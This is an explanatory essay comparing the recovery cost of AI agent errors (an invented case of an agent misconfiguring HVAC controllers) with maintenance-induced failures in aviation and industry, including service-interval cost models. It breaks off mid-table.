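# Recovery costs and AI agent autonomy: what maintenance engineering can teach

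## What does it cost to undo a mistake, and why does that bear on autonomy?

Recovery cost is everything people spend or lose in undoing a mistake: the time it takes to find the fault, the labour, travel and parts for the repair, the hours the system is out of use, and whatever no repair can bring back. Maintenance engineers face it whenever they open up a working machine. It now matters for artificial intelligence as well, because companies have begun to use AI agents, systems that not only answer questions but also carry out tasks by taking actions such as changing files, settings or machines. An agent can act in seconds, but people can need hours or days to undo the action, and sometimes one of them has to travel to the machine. The question is whether recovery cost should help decide what an agent may do without asking.

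Suppose an agent manages heating and ventilation in an office building, where a small computer, called a controller, runs each large piece of equipment. The building's operator asks the agent to give all the controllers the same communication settings. The agent picks the wrong transmission speed and sends it to two controllers on separate networks. Controller A has a second connection, so the operator has the agent use it to load a saved copy of the old settings. A works again twenty minutes after the mistake. Controller B, an older model, keeps transmitting at the wrong speed and accepts no further commands, so a technician has to go up to the roof to fix it.

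AAON, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, warns in its troubleshooting guidance that a single device set to the wrong speed will periodically disrupt communication across its whole network. Under the Siemens instructions *Connect to NK823x in Emergency Mode*, someone must take the cover off a building-control unit, set a small switch and press a reset button before the management software can reach the unit again. The use of AI agents on such equipment is less settled. Johnson Controls (2026) reports that its AI control of air handling issued thousands of commands per piece of equipment at one customer, and it now sells an assistant that executes approved workflows. But Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and found none that reported sustained operational use.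 They place autonomous operation by agents at the research stage.

### Autonomy, restoration and what remains

An agent's autonomy is how much it does between human interventions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. It grades autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer who only monitors. It also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. In the invented case, the agent had a tool for writing settings to controllers, and its autonomy determined whether it could use that tool on controller B without asking.

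An autonomy policy is a set of rules that specify in advance which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval and which are off limits. When an action needs approval, a person reviews it before the agent performs it.

One of the two ways to correct a mistake is restoration, which returns the system to the state it was in, or to the state it should now be in. These two states can differ. Suppose the caretaker had changed the weekend schedule on controller A ten minutes after the agent's mistake. Loading the saved copy would have removed both the wrong speed and the caretaker's change. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports the same problem in controlled tests with text files. Whenever someone had edited the file after the agent, restoring the whole saved copy erased the later edit.

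Compensation, such as a refund or a correction, makes up for an effect that nobody can reverse. The landlord cannot give back the comfortable afternoon that the tenants below controller B lost, but can reduce their rent. Which remedy applies depends on what a command caused as well as on the command itself. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, reverting a local file does not retract a release that has already gone out.

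Residual loss is the damage that remains after restoration and compensation. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) allows for it by defining recovery as moving from a harmed state to a safe one where the harm has been remedied "wherever possible".

### The parts of the bill

Recovery cost has seven parts. The table shows them for the two controllers, using invented figures. Building staff time costs $60 an hour and the technician's time costs $120 an hour.

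| Part | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: noticing that something is wrong | An alarm names the controller; 5 minutes, $5 | Readings drop out across the network; 30 minutes, $30 |
| Diagnosis: finding the cause | The operator compares the settings with the saved copy; 10 minutes, $10 | The operator rules out one device after another; 90 minutes, $90 |
| Labour: the repair itself | 5 minutes, $5 | 2 hours of the technician's time, $240 |
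| Travel and access | None | 2 hours of driving, $240; 2 hours for a staff member who escorts the technician on the roof, $120 |
| Parts | None | A new controller, because the old one does not restart, $600 |
| Downtime | 20 minutes, which nobody notices | 26 hours; a rent credit for the tenants, $250 |
| Residual loss | A short gap in the temperature record | A day's gap in the record; a floor of people who worked badly |
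| Total | $20 | $1,570, and a residual loss without a price |

The repair accounts for less than a sixth of B's bill. Most of the money is spent on reaching the machine and replacing it, and most of the 26 hours are spent waiting. Detection and diagnosis also cost more, because a fault on a shared line shows up in devices that are not faulty.

The recovery cost could also grow. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the cost of a wrong action includes everything it sets in motion, since an agent usually works in several steps and builds each on the last. If the agent had then rescheduled the building's night cooling, assuming that every controller was receiving its commands, someone would have had to undo that as well.

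Recovery cost is asymmetric when it is much larger than the cost of the action that made it necessary. Sending each setting cost the agent perhaps a fraction of a cent, so even controller A meets this definition. Almost any human involvement is expensive next to a computer command, so the ratio alone is a poor guide. The two controllers differ in the absolute cost of recovery, and only B requires someone to travel.

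### Three things that recovery cost is not

The probability of error is how likely the agent is to get an action wrong. In the invented case, this probability was the same for both controllers because the same agent misjudged the same setting, but one bill was nearly eighty times the other. A more accurate agent would send fewer wrong settings to both controllers but would not change the gap between the bills.

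Severity is how much harm a mistake does before anyone corrects it. An agent that unlocks every outside door of a hospital pharmacy for four minutes at night has created a serious danger, but if nobody walked in, recovery takes only a single command and a look at the door log. A controller that locks up and ventilates an empty storeroom harms no one, yet a technician still has to make the trip. If a thief had taken medicines from the pharmacy, the whole loss would count towards severity, and any part of it that nobody could recover would also count towards residual loss. Anyone who adds severity and residual loss together therefore has to avoid counting that part twice. Waghmare and Sufi similarly don't use reversibility as a substitute for severity, because an action that someone can compensate for may still do serious harm first.

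Reversibility is usually treated as a yes-or-no property, and both controllers have it. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) argue that this is too coarse for decisions about safety, because undoing an action may take a long, expensive or disruptive process. In their example of a shopping agent, every step costs one unit except returning a shipped item, which costs ten. Removing an item from the cart therefore costs one. Undoing an order, so that the item is back in the cart, costs three if the shop has not yet shipped it (cancel, search, add to cart) and twelve if it has (return, search, add to cart).

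Those are the costs when every step works. But adding to the cart can fail because the product has become unavailable. The agent must then search and try again, and this can happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost of undoing the order has no upper bound. Canonaco and colleagues therefore define two recovery budgets: a weak one, the cost of the cheapest route that might succeed, and a strong one, the most that a guaranteed route can cost. Only the strong budget limits the total cost. Controller B also has a cheap route, in which the reset works and nobody needs the $600 replacement, but a manager who budgeted for that route would have been $600 short.

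A yes-or-no label can also rest on an unstated judgement about cost. In *Revisable by Design* (2026), an action counts as irreversible if no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive", so someone has to decide what is prohibitive, and for whom. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) make that judgement explicit by having reversibility depend partly on "practical rollback cost". They put a draft that a caseworker can amend on a lower level than a completed filing that takes a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse.

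Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify nearly a million actions taken by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much reversing the other 99.2% would cost. That group would include the commands to both controller A and controller B.

### Why the cost can go unseen

Developers and their customers measure the agent's side of the work closely, because they pay for it by the unit. Anthropic can report that a typical stretch of work by its coding agent lasts about 45 seconds. *Efficient Agents* (2025) judges agents by their "cost-of-pass", the cost of one attempt divided by the rate of success:

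cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ success rate

The cost of an attempt is the price of its tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. An agent that spends two cents per attempt and succeeds 98% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 2.04 cents. That figure is the same whether each failure costs $20 to clean up, as with controller A, or $1,570, as with controller B. Averaged over all attempts, cleanup would add 40 cents per attempt for controller A and $31.40 for controller B.

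*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, measures work by the number of new requests to the model and calculates spending from token use. One part of the study cost $92.19, of which $39.73 went on a simulated user, itself a model. This accounting is sensible for an experiment in which nobody has to clean up afterwards, but it becomes misleading when a company uses it for a working building.

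The human work of recovery isn't metered this way. For controller B, the operator's two hours are absorbed into an ordinary shift. The technician's invoice arrives weeks later, is charged to the maintenance budget and need not mention an agent. The person who chose the agent may never see these costs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 documented incidents and reports that the person who delegates the task, the person harmed and the person who must repair the damage are often different people. In one case, similar to the invented one, a telecommunications company's bot kept sending out field technicians by mistake. Because the incidents are all publicly reported failures, they show that this separation occurs but not how common it is overall.

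Surveys of office work give a rough idea of the scale, though they concern poor documents and code more than actions on machines. Fortune (2025) reported on research among 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% of whom had received low-quality AI-generated work in the past month. They spent just under two hours dealing with each piece. Willison (2025) quotes the researchers as writing that such work "transfers the effort from creator to receiver". In a Workday survey of 3,200 employees, according to Quartz, 85% said that AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, but Workday reported that roughly 37% of that time was lost to corrections and similar rework. These are people's own estimates, and the need to collect them by survey suggests that the usual records capture little of this time.

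*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 with any mechanism for rollback, which means reversing what a bad record has led an agent to decide or do. Even fewer had a mechanism that could reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

### The claim, and the comparison with maintenance

The claim to test is that autonomy policies neglect recovery cost. A policy takes that cost into account if it treats the two controllers differently even though the agent, the command and the chance of error are the same. Some recent proposals would pass this test. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. Their suggested policy lets an agent act first and notify someone afterwards if it can restore the earlier state itself, but has it ask each time if recovery needs a human or the action changes the physical state of something.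 That policy would distinguish A from B, but not B from a machine three days' journey away, because both fall into the same class. These are also only proposals, whereas the claim concerns rules that companies already follow.

Maintenance is a useful comparison because it, too, is skilled work on running systems, and the work can itself do damage. A mechanic who opens a healthy pump to inspect it may leave it worse than before. Engineers call failures caused by servicing or repair "maintenance-induced failures", and they have tried to count them and to measure the effort of putting systems right. The case for counting is stronger with agents, because a mechanic who damages a pump will probably spend the afternoon repairing it, which gives him a reason to think about recovery before he starts, whether or not a policy tells him to. The agent that locked up controller B had no time of its own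 at stake, so if recovery cost is to influence what it does, someone has to write that cost into the rules.

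## How often does maintenance introduce new faults?

A machine is easier to take apart than to put back together. *Human Performance Problems in Maintenance* (2003), by James Reason and Alan Hobbs, illustrates this with a bolt that carries eight nuts, marked A to H. The nuts can come off in only one order, because each one blocks the next, but they can go back on in 8! = 40,320 orders, only one of which is right. The mechanic can see which nut to remove next, but when putting them back he has to remember the order or look it up, and nothing about the bolt prevents him from getting it wrong.

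That count leaves out the chance that he forgets a nut. Real jobs also involve poor light, cramped spaces, time pressure and sometimes a change of shift halfway through. *Maintenance error*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists common errors, including missing steps, fitting the wrong replacement parts, reassembling things incorrectly, leaving tools inside, setting instruments to the wrong value and leaving safety features disconnected. The wrong setting is the closest counterpart to the agent's mistake with controller B. The disconnected safety feature may be the hardest to notice, because the machine can run normally until the feature is needed.

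The same maintenance errors keep recurring. In 1997 Hobbs collected 86 incidents from experienced aircraft mechanics, who recognised more than half as having happened before. Reason and Hobbs take this as evidence that certain tasks lead people into the same mistake, whoever does the work. If so, engineers should be able to measure how often servicing goes wrong. Several have tried, and the main difficulty has been deciding what to compare the faults with.

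### Waddington's bombers

In July 1943 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had about 40 Liberators, heavy bombers that hunted submarines, at Ballykelly in Northern Ireland. Only about 20 could fly at any given time. Conrad Waddington, a biologist in the operational research section of the RAF's Coastal Command, started with the repair records rather than the usual remedy of more inspections to catch problems early. His team also talked to the maintenance crews and watched them work.

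Ignizio (2010) recounts in *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* that the team plotted unscheduled repairs against the hours an aircraft had flown since its last scheduled inspection, in ten-hour steps. Inspections took place about every 50 hours. Repairs jumped just after each inspection, then declined to roughly six per ten hours by the time the next one was almost due.

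Waddington concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". He also noted that breakdowns showed no sign of increasing again at 40 to 50 hours. An inspection might be worth a burst of repairs if the aircraft would otherwise have begun to wear out, but these aircraft were not wearing out when the mechanics inspected them.

However, if some aircraft crashed or went in for inspection early, the fleet would have flown fewer hours in the later steps and needed fewer repairs, even if the aircraft were no more reliable. Ignizio doesn't say whether Waddington adjusted for this.

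The RAF then lengthened the interval between inspections, changed which components they covered, reorganised the mechanics' work and rewrote the instructions. According to Ignizio, the effective size of the Coastal Command fleet grew by more than 60%. Because the RAF made several changes at once, we can't tell from this gain how much harm the old inspections had done. Better instructions or a better allocation of mechanics could have put more aircraft in the air even if the old inspections had caused no faults.

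The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), gives another reason for caution. In a trial with a different Coastal Command squadron, which flew Whitley bombers, researchers had the squadron fly patrols whenever the weather allowed and added flights until one aircraft was always waiting for a mechanic. In three of the trial's five months, the squadron beat its previous record for flying per aircraft by 61%. The history attributes most of this gain to flight planning, since the squadron changed little about its maintenance beyond keeping the mechanics fully occupied. Neither account connects the two figures, so their closeness may be a coincidence, but the trial shows that Coastal Command could achieve a gain of that size without making inspections less harmful.

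### Early failure in airline components

In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines identified six patterns in how the failure rates of aircraft components change with age. In the most common pattern, which about 68% of component types followed, the failure rate starts high, soon falls, and then stays level or rises slowly. Engineers call the first part of this curve "infant mortality".

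The 68% is a share of component types, though people often misread it as a share of failures. Suppose an airline has a thousand fuel pumps of a type that fails at twice its normal rate for the first 50 hours. If the normal rate is one failure per 10,000 hours, the airline can expect about 10 failures in the first 50 hours and about 95 in the next 950. This type of pump belongs to the 68%, yet fewer than a tenth of its failures come early, and only about five of the 105 result from the higher early rate.

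The pattern also doesn't show that the mechanic caused the failure. A new pump can fail early because of a manufacturing defect. The failure is maintenance-induced only if the mechanic fitted the pump badly or damaged something else while reaching it.

Later writers have greatly overstated such findings. *Managing human error in maintenance*, a guide from the consultancy Assetivity, opens by claiming that over 50% of all equipment fails prematurely after maintenance. But the figures it then cites are shares of component types, unplanned shutdowns and human errors, not of the equipment that mechanics had serviced.

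### The first hours after an inspection

The most careful attempt to measure the effect in private flying is *Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance* (Scarpazza and Hutter, 2025). It uses US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records from January 2008 to November 2024 on general aviation, which covers most flying outside airlines and charter companies. The records contain 16,635 accidents and serious incidents involving general aviation airplanes. For 5,696 of these, investigators had established how many hours the airframe had flown since its last inspection. In *Quantifying maintenance risk*, Mike Busch, a mechanic who writes for the US pilots' association AOPA, mistakenly gives 16,635 as the number in this smaller group.

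A plain count of these events would be misleading. Most private owners fly little between annual inspections, and training and rental airplanes are usually inspected every 100 flying hours. Most flying therefore happens soon after an inspection, and so do most accidents, whatever their cause. To correct for this, Scarpazza and Hutter needed to know how all flying hours, including the uneventful ones, divide up by time since inspection, but nobody records that information.

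They used accidents with purely human causes as a substitute. A pilot who misjudges a landing should be as likely to do it five hours after an inspection as ninety hours after, so such accidents should follow the same distribution as the flying itself. Scarpazza and Hutter compared 579 events for which investigators had found human causes and no aircraft causes with 983 for which they had found aircraft causes and no human ones. The relative risk at *t* hours after an inspection is then:

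relative risk(*t*) = share of aircraft-only events at *t* ÷ share of human-only events at *t*

At the one-hour mark, Scarpazza and Hutter's fitted curves give 3.47% of aircraft-only events per hour of flying and 2.59% of human-only events, a ratio of 1.34. A ratio of 1 means the average risk over all the hours these airplanes fly. The table converts the ratio into a rate for single-engine airplanes by multiplying it by 8.6, their average number of aircraft-only events per million hours. Scarpazza and Hutter tabulate the rates for the first 15 hours, and the rates for later hours use the same multiplication.

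| Hours since inspection | Risk compared with the average | Aircraft-only events per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.8% higher | 11.5 |
| 2 | 30.0% higher | 11.2 |
| 5 | 23.9% higher | 10.7 |
| 15 | 12.5% higher | 9.7 |
| 31 | Level | 8.6 |
| 188 | 43.6% lower | 4.9 |
| 327 | Level | 8.6 |
| 478 | 37.1% higher | 11.8 |

The extra risk is small in absolute terms. If a million single-engine airplanes each flew 15 hours after an inspection, they would have about 27 more aircraft-only events than at the average rate, or one extra event for every 37,000 inspections.

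Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups (p = 0.001). Scarpazza and Hutter also used a second method, which gave an average increase of 23% over the first 200 hours (95% confidence interval 10% to 36%). This increase shows that aircraft-only events tend to come sooner after an inspection than human-only events do. It can't be extra risk per hour flown, because the relative risk in the formula averages out at 1 over all flying. The paper gives no margin of error for the hour-by-hour curve, so the 33.8% is less certain than it looks.

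### Does the baseline hold?

The estimate assumes that accidents caused purely by human error rise and fall with the amount of flying, which may not hold just after an annual inspection. An owner whose airplane has spent weeks in the workshop may be out of practice and make more mistakes in the first few hours, which would inflate the baseline and hide some of the harm from maintenance. Or he might fly with extra care because he distrusts recent repairs, in which case the baseline would be too low and the harm would look too large.

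The mix of airplanes is a bigger worry. Suppose that elderly private airplanes fly 30 hours a year and suffer most of the mechanical failures, while training airplanes fly up to 100 hours between inspections and suffer most of the pilot errors. Mechanical failures would then cluster at low hours since inspection even if no mechanic had made a mistake, because the airplanes that break down fly so few hours between inspections. Scarpazza and Hutter's comparison doesn't separate these groups. Matching each airplane with others of similar age and use would be a stronger test.

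The comparison also excludes all 3,719 events with both human and aircraft causes, which may remove some of the clearest cases. If an investigator recorded a loose fuel line as an aircraft cause and the mechanic who left it loose as a human cause, the accident would be excluded. The remaining 983 events may therefore include relatively few that investigators traced to a mechanic's mistake.

Even with a sound baseline, the data couldn't separate mechanics' errors from early failures of new parts, both of which Scarpazza and Hutter name as known causes of trouble after maintenance. The NTSB data give the hours since the last inspection, but not which parts the mechanic replaced, removed and refitted, or never touched. An AI agent that changes settings can make a mistake like a mechanic's, but it doesn't install new parts that may be defective. Only some of the 33.8% therefore has a counterpart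 in the agent's work, and nobody knows how much.

### Would fewer inspections be safer?

Each inspection returns an airplane to the start of the risky period, so Busch suggests in his AOPA column that owners might be safer with an interval of, say, 300 hours or 24 months than with the present 100 hours or 12 months. He also reads the curve as showing that a mechanical failure is more likely than a pilot's mistake to bring an airplane down in the first 30 hours or so after an inspection. That is wrong, because Scarpazza and Hutter use the human-only accidents to estimate how much flying takes place at each point, so their ratio doesn't show which kind of accident is more common.

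The case for longer intervals is more plausible, but the curve can't establish it, because inspections also remove faults. Suppose that a million inspections introduce 30 faults that cause accidents and find 100 cracks that would have caused accidents later. The NTSB's records would include the 30 accidents but not the 100 that were prevented. An analyst who saw only those records would conclude that inspections do harm, even though skipping them would lead to 70 more accidents.

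The low point at 188 hours is also a poor guide to how other airplanes would do if they flew that long without an inspection. Airplanes on a 100-hour schedule almost never reach 188 hours, and an airplane flown 30 hours a year never does. The few that do are mostly airplanes that fly a great deal within one year, and they may differ from the others in age, upkeep or pilot. The fitted curves put only about 5% of the events beyond 200 hours, or roughly 45 aircraft-only and 30 human-only events. The later rise, including the peak at 478 hours, is based on those events.

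Flying hours are also the wrong measure for some kinds of damage. Corrosion can advance while an airplane sits in a hangar, so an owner can't use a curve drawn in flying hours to judge whether 24 months is too long.

Waddington's evidence is somewhat better on this point, because the RAF lengthened the interval between inspections without a severe drop in the fleet's reliability. But the original interval of 50 hours was short, and the other changes obscure the effect of lengthening it. A fair test would put similar aircraft on different intervals and compare all their mechanical failures. Without such a test, engineers have to use a model to compare the faults an inspection introduces with those it finds.

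### Maintenance errors as a share of accidents

Some researchers have avoided the problem of timing by counting the accidents that investigators blamed on maintenance. Goldman, Fiedler and King (2002) searched the NTSB's reports for 1988 to 1997 in *General Aviation Maintenance-Related Accidents*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their abstract gives 1,503 reports with at least one maintenance-related cause or factor, but their analysis uses 1,474, which is 7.1% of the 20,884 general aviation accidents in the period. The maintenance-related accidents killed 504 people.

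Installation was the largest category, with 295 accidents, which fits Reason's point about reassembly. Goldman and colleagues could identify the type of error in nearly all of these:

| Installation error | Accidents |
|---|---|
| A fastener, such as a nut or bracket, wrongly attached | 83 |
| A working part wrongly connected, such as a crimped fuel line | 64 |
| A component left out | 63 |
| The wrong part | 49 |
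| Parts reversed or cross-connected | 29 |

Goldman and colleagues consider 7.1% a conservative estimate. They searched by the NTSB's maintenance codes, so they would have missed an accident that an investigator coded only as a landing gear problem.

In *Causes and Trends in Maintenance-Related Accidents in FAA-Certified Single Engine Piston Aircraft*, Boyd and Stolzer (2015) searched the wording of the NTSB's findings for 1989 to 2013 and attributed 4.8% of accidents to maintenance, a lower share than in the earlier study. They covered only single-engine piston airplanes and left out instructional flights and amateur-built aircraft, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that mechanics had improved. The rate of maintenance-related accidents was 4.3 per million flying hours in the first five years and 3.7 in the last five, a difference that chance could explain. These accidents were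 about as likely to be fatal as other accidents (9.4% against 11.1%).

Boyd and Stolzer found that a quarter of the maintenance-related accidents happened within a month of the annual inspection. That share looks high, since about 8% of accidents would fall in any one month if owners flew evenly through the year. But investigators had already blamed these accidents on maintenance, and they may be more likely to suspect the mechanic when the work is recent. Boyd and Stolzer don't compare these accidents with others, but Scarpazza and Hutter do.

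Power stations show a similar clustering. Reason and Hobbs cite an earlier finding that 56% of forced outages at coal-fired stations occurred less than a week after a planned or maintenance shutdown. The finding doesn't measure how many shutdowns led to an outage. If outages were timed at random, about 2% would fall in the week after a shutdown at stations with one planned shutdown a year, and about 23% at stations with one a month. The observed 56% is well above both, but part of the excess may come from the restart itself, since heating a cold boiler strains it even if the maintenance was done correctly.

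Reason and Hobbs also combine four surveys of nuclear plants, three American and one Japanese. Maintenance, calibration and testing accounted for 42% to 65% of the human performance problems, compared with 8% to 30% for normal operation. This is good evidence that people's mistakes concentrate in maintenance, but it doesn't show how many jobs went well. Reason and Hobbs estimate that an outage caused or prolonged by maintenance costs a US nuclear plant around a million dollars a day, so even a rare mistake can be expensive.

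Accident figures also leave out most maintenance problems. *Sector demographics and activity* (2026), from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, counts 91 maintenance-related accidents between 2014 and 2025, none of them fatal. It also counts 130 serious incidents and 2,081 lesser ones, or about 23 lesser incidents for every accident. A fault that a mechanic catches on the ground may never be counted, though someone still has to spend time fixing it.

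None of these studies gives the share of jobs that leave a new fault behind, which is the number a maintenance manager would most like to have. Calculating it would require counting all the jobs, including the thousands that went well, and tracing later faults back to them. A company that uses AI agents could count the jobs easily, because its software can log every action an agent takes. Tracing the faults would be as hard as it is in aviation. If controller B fails a month after an agent changed its settings, a technician still has to work out whether the agent caused the fault.

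## When do maintenance engineers judge that intervening is worth the risk?

To decide how often to service a machine, an engineer has to predict what state the work will leave it in. Lindqvist's *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2006) describes the two possibilities in the simplest models. A perfect repair makes the machine as good as new, and its failure rate starts again from the beginning. A minimal repair leaves it "as bad as old", meaning that it runs but is as likely to fail as it was just before it broke down.

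Hoang Pham and Hongzhou Wang reviewed a wider range of outcomes in 1996. *Imperfect Maintenance Models, from Theory to Practice* (De Carlo and Arleo, 2017) lists five outcomes, which the table illustrates with a water pump.

| Outcome | State of the machine afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | As good as new | The mechanic installs a new pump |
| Imperfect | Better than before, but not new | New bearings in a worn casing |
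| Minimal | As bad as old | A new fuse |
| Worse | Running, but more likely to fail than before | A shaft slightly out of line after reassembly |
| Worst | Broken by the work itself | A cracked casing |

Controller B belongs in the last row because it stopped accepting commands as soon as the agent changed its speed. A safety feature that a mechanic forgets to reconnect belongs in the row above.

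### How models describe the effect of a repair

In *Imperfect repair*, Brown and Proschan (1983) assume that each time a device fails, it has a fixed probability of a perfect repair and otherwise gets a minimal one. If that probability is 25%, an average of one failure in four leads to a perfect repair, and the device keeps ageing between perfect repairs. Drent, Kapodistria and Resing (2019), in *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities*, apply the same rule to the preventive servicing of wind turbines. They note that servicing can be less than perfect because a technician may misidentify the root cause and repair the wrong thing.

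Kijima (1989), in *Some results for repairable systems with general repair*, replaced the two extremes with a sliding scale. His models give each machine a virtual age. A machine with a virtual age of 500 hours behaves like a new one that has run for 500 hours without failing. If *X*ₙ is the running time before the *n*th repair, counted from the previous one, and *A*ₙ is the degree of that repair, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (minimal), the virtual age *V*ₙ after the repair is:

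Model I: *V*ₙ = *V*ₙ₋₁ + *A*ₙ·*X*ₙ

Model II: *V*ₙ = *A*ₙ·(*V*ₙ₋₁ + *X*ₙ)

Suppose a pump runs for 1,000 hours, fails and gets a repair of degree 0.5, then runs for another 600 hours and gets a second such repair. Both models put its virtual age at 500 hours after the first repair. After the second, Model I gives 800 hours, because the repair removes half of the latest 600 hours of wear and none of the older wear. Model II gives 550 hours, because the repair halves the full 1,100 hours of virtual age the pump had reached by then.

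Neither version allows for repairs that do harm, but a value above 1 would. *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (2010) calls such repairs "worse-than-old". With a value of 1.2, a pump that had run for 1,000 hours before its first repair would afterwards behave like one that had run for 1,200 hours.

Virtual age can represent the harm done by a repair only if that harm resembles ageing. Lindqvist points out that virtual age has no influence on failures if the failure rate is constant. In the model, then, even a bad repair cannot make such a component more likely to fail, although a mechanic can leave a nut loose on it as easily as on any other.

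Cha, Finkelstein and Levitin (2021), in *On the delayed worse-than-minimal repair model and its application to preventive replacement*, get around this by tying the failure rate to the number of past repairs. In their basic model, a machine that has had *N* repairs fails at (1 + α*N*) times the normal rate for its age. With α = 0.1, an owner who would otherwise expect 10 failures over some period should expect about 17. Most of their examples concern damage from the failure itself, such as a broken elevator cable that puts more load on the others. But they also mention programmers who introduce new bugs while fixing old ones, which is much closer to what an AI agent might do.

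De Carlo and Arleo also describe a simpler model, by Chan and Downs, in which each preventive service has a probability *p* of leaving the unit in a failed state. Adding *p* is enough to account for maintenance-induced failures in the usual calculation of how often to service a machine.

### A service interval that counts induced faults

Suppose a pump's owner has it serviced every *T* hours. Each service makes it as good as new, except that with probability *p* the mechanic also introduces a fault, which someone finds and corrects straight away. If the pump breaks down between services, it gets a minimal repair.

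The pump's lifetime follows a Weibull distribution, a standard description of wear, with shape 2 and scale η. Shape 2 means that the failure rate rises in proportion to age: at age *t* it is 2*t*/η². Adding up this rate from 0 to *T* gives the expected number of failures between services:

expected failures = (*T*/η)²

The scale η is therefore the age by which the owner could expect one failure if nobody serviced the pump.

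Let *c* be the cost of a service, *r* the cost of putting an induced fault right and *f* the cost of an ordinary failure. On average, one interval costs *c* + *p*·*r* + *f*·(*T*/η)². Dividing by *T* gives the cost per hour:

*C*(*T*) = (*c* + *p*·*r*)/*T* + *f*·*T*/η²

Without *p*·*r*, this is a textbook formula. The *Maintainability, Availability & Operational Readiness Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* also calculates the hourly cost from the cost of the planned work, the cost of a minimal repair and the expected number of failures.

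The first term falls as *T* grows, because the owner pays for fewer services and fewer induced faults. The second term rises, because an older pump fails more often. The cost is lowest where its slope, −(*c* + *p*·*r*)/*T*² + *f*/η², equals zero, which gives the best interval:

*T*\* = η·√((*c* + *p*·*r*)/*f*)

In this example, η is 1,000 hours and costs are in hundreds of dollars. A service costs $200 (*c* = 2) and a failure costs $5,000 (*f* = 50). If servicing never introduced faults, the best interval would be 1,000 × √(2/50) = 200 hours. If one service in ten introduces a fault that costs $6,000 to fix (*p* = 0.1, *r* = 60), the best interval becomes 1,000 × √(8/50) = 400 hours. The table gives the costs per 1,000 hours of running.

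| Interval | Services | Induced faults | Ordinary failures | Total | Total if *p* were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | $2,000 | $6,000 | $500 | $8,500 | $2,500 |
| 200 hours | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 400 hours | $500 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| 800 hours | $250 | $750 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $4,250 |

An owner who ignored induced faults would choose a 200-hour interval, expecting to pay $2,000 but paying $5,000. Moving to 400 hours doubles ordinary failures from 0.2 to 0.4 per 1,000 hours but still saves $1,000.

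### Why a costly recovery argues for fewer interventions

For each service, the owner pays *c* for certain and risks having to pay *r*, in return for a pump that is less likely to fail. A higher *r* raises the expected cost of a service but not its benefit, so the owner should wait until more wear has built up and there is more to gain. If an induced fault cost only $600 to fix, the best interval between services would be 228 hours. At $60,000, it would be 1,114 hours. At that cost, an owner who planned to scrap the pump after 1,000 hours shouldn't service it at all, because a service halfway through would reduce the expected cost of failures by $2,500 but would cost $6,200, including the risk of an induced fault.

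*r* matters only relative to the other costs. Suppose the pump stands on a remote island, and every service, induced fault and ordinary failure costs ten times as much. The best interval is still 400 hours, because the tenfold increase cancels out in the formula. Remoteness justifies fewer interventions only if it raises the cost of recovering from a bad service proportionally more than the cost of an ordinary failure.

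That condition is easier to meet when the intervention needs no visit. An agent can change a controller's settings for a fraction of a cent, so *c* is close to zero. If *p* were also zero, the agent should intervene almost continuously, according to the formula. With *c* = 0 but the original *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 60, the best interval is 346 hours, not much shorter than the mechanic's 400. When acting is nearly free, the expected recovery cost is almost the only thing in the formula that limits how often the agent should intervene.

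### Items that do not wear out

If an item fails at a constant rate λ, the expected number of failures between services is λ*T*, and the cost per hour becomes:

*C*(*T*) = (*c* + *p*·*r*)/*T* + *f*·λ

The cost of ordinary failures no longer depends on the servicing interval, so servicing brings no benefit and the owner should never do it, even if the mechanic never makes a mistake. If the failure rate falls with age, as it does during infant mortality, making the item as good as new is harmful because it replaces a proven item with one at the start of its risky period. *Preventive Maintenance of a Two-Unit Priority Standby System with Repair* (2026) reaches a similar result for a machine with a backup. Preventive maintenance helps if the main unit's expected remaining life shortens with age, but not if it lengthens.

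Many real components are like this. In Nowlan and Heap's airline data, only about 11% of component types aged in a way that a fixed age limit could help with. Waddington's bombers also fit the pattern over the 50 hours he observed.

Software doesn't wear out, but a working controller can still become riskier with time, as attackers discover flaws in its software or the building around it changes. An agent therefore can't assume that it should leave the controller alone forever. An engineer would have to check whether the failure rate is rising before applying either formula.

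### Choosing tasks by their consequences

Reliability-centred maintenance, the subject of Nowlan and Heap's 1978 book of the same name, starts with the consequences of a failure. The engineer first asks whether the operating crew would notice the failure during normal work. If they would, the engineer asks whether it could endanger anyone and, if not, whether it would interrupt operations. The answers determine what a maintenance task has to achieve.

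| Consequence of the failure | What a scheduled task must achieve | What happens if no task does |
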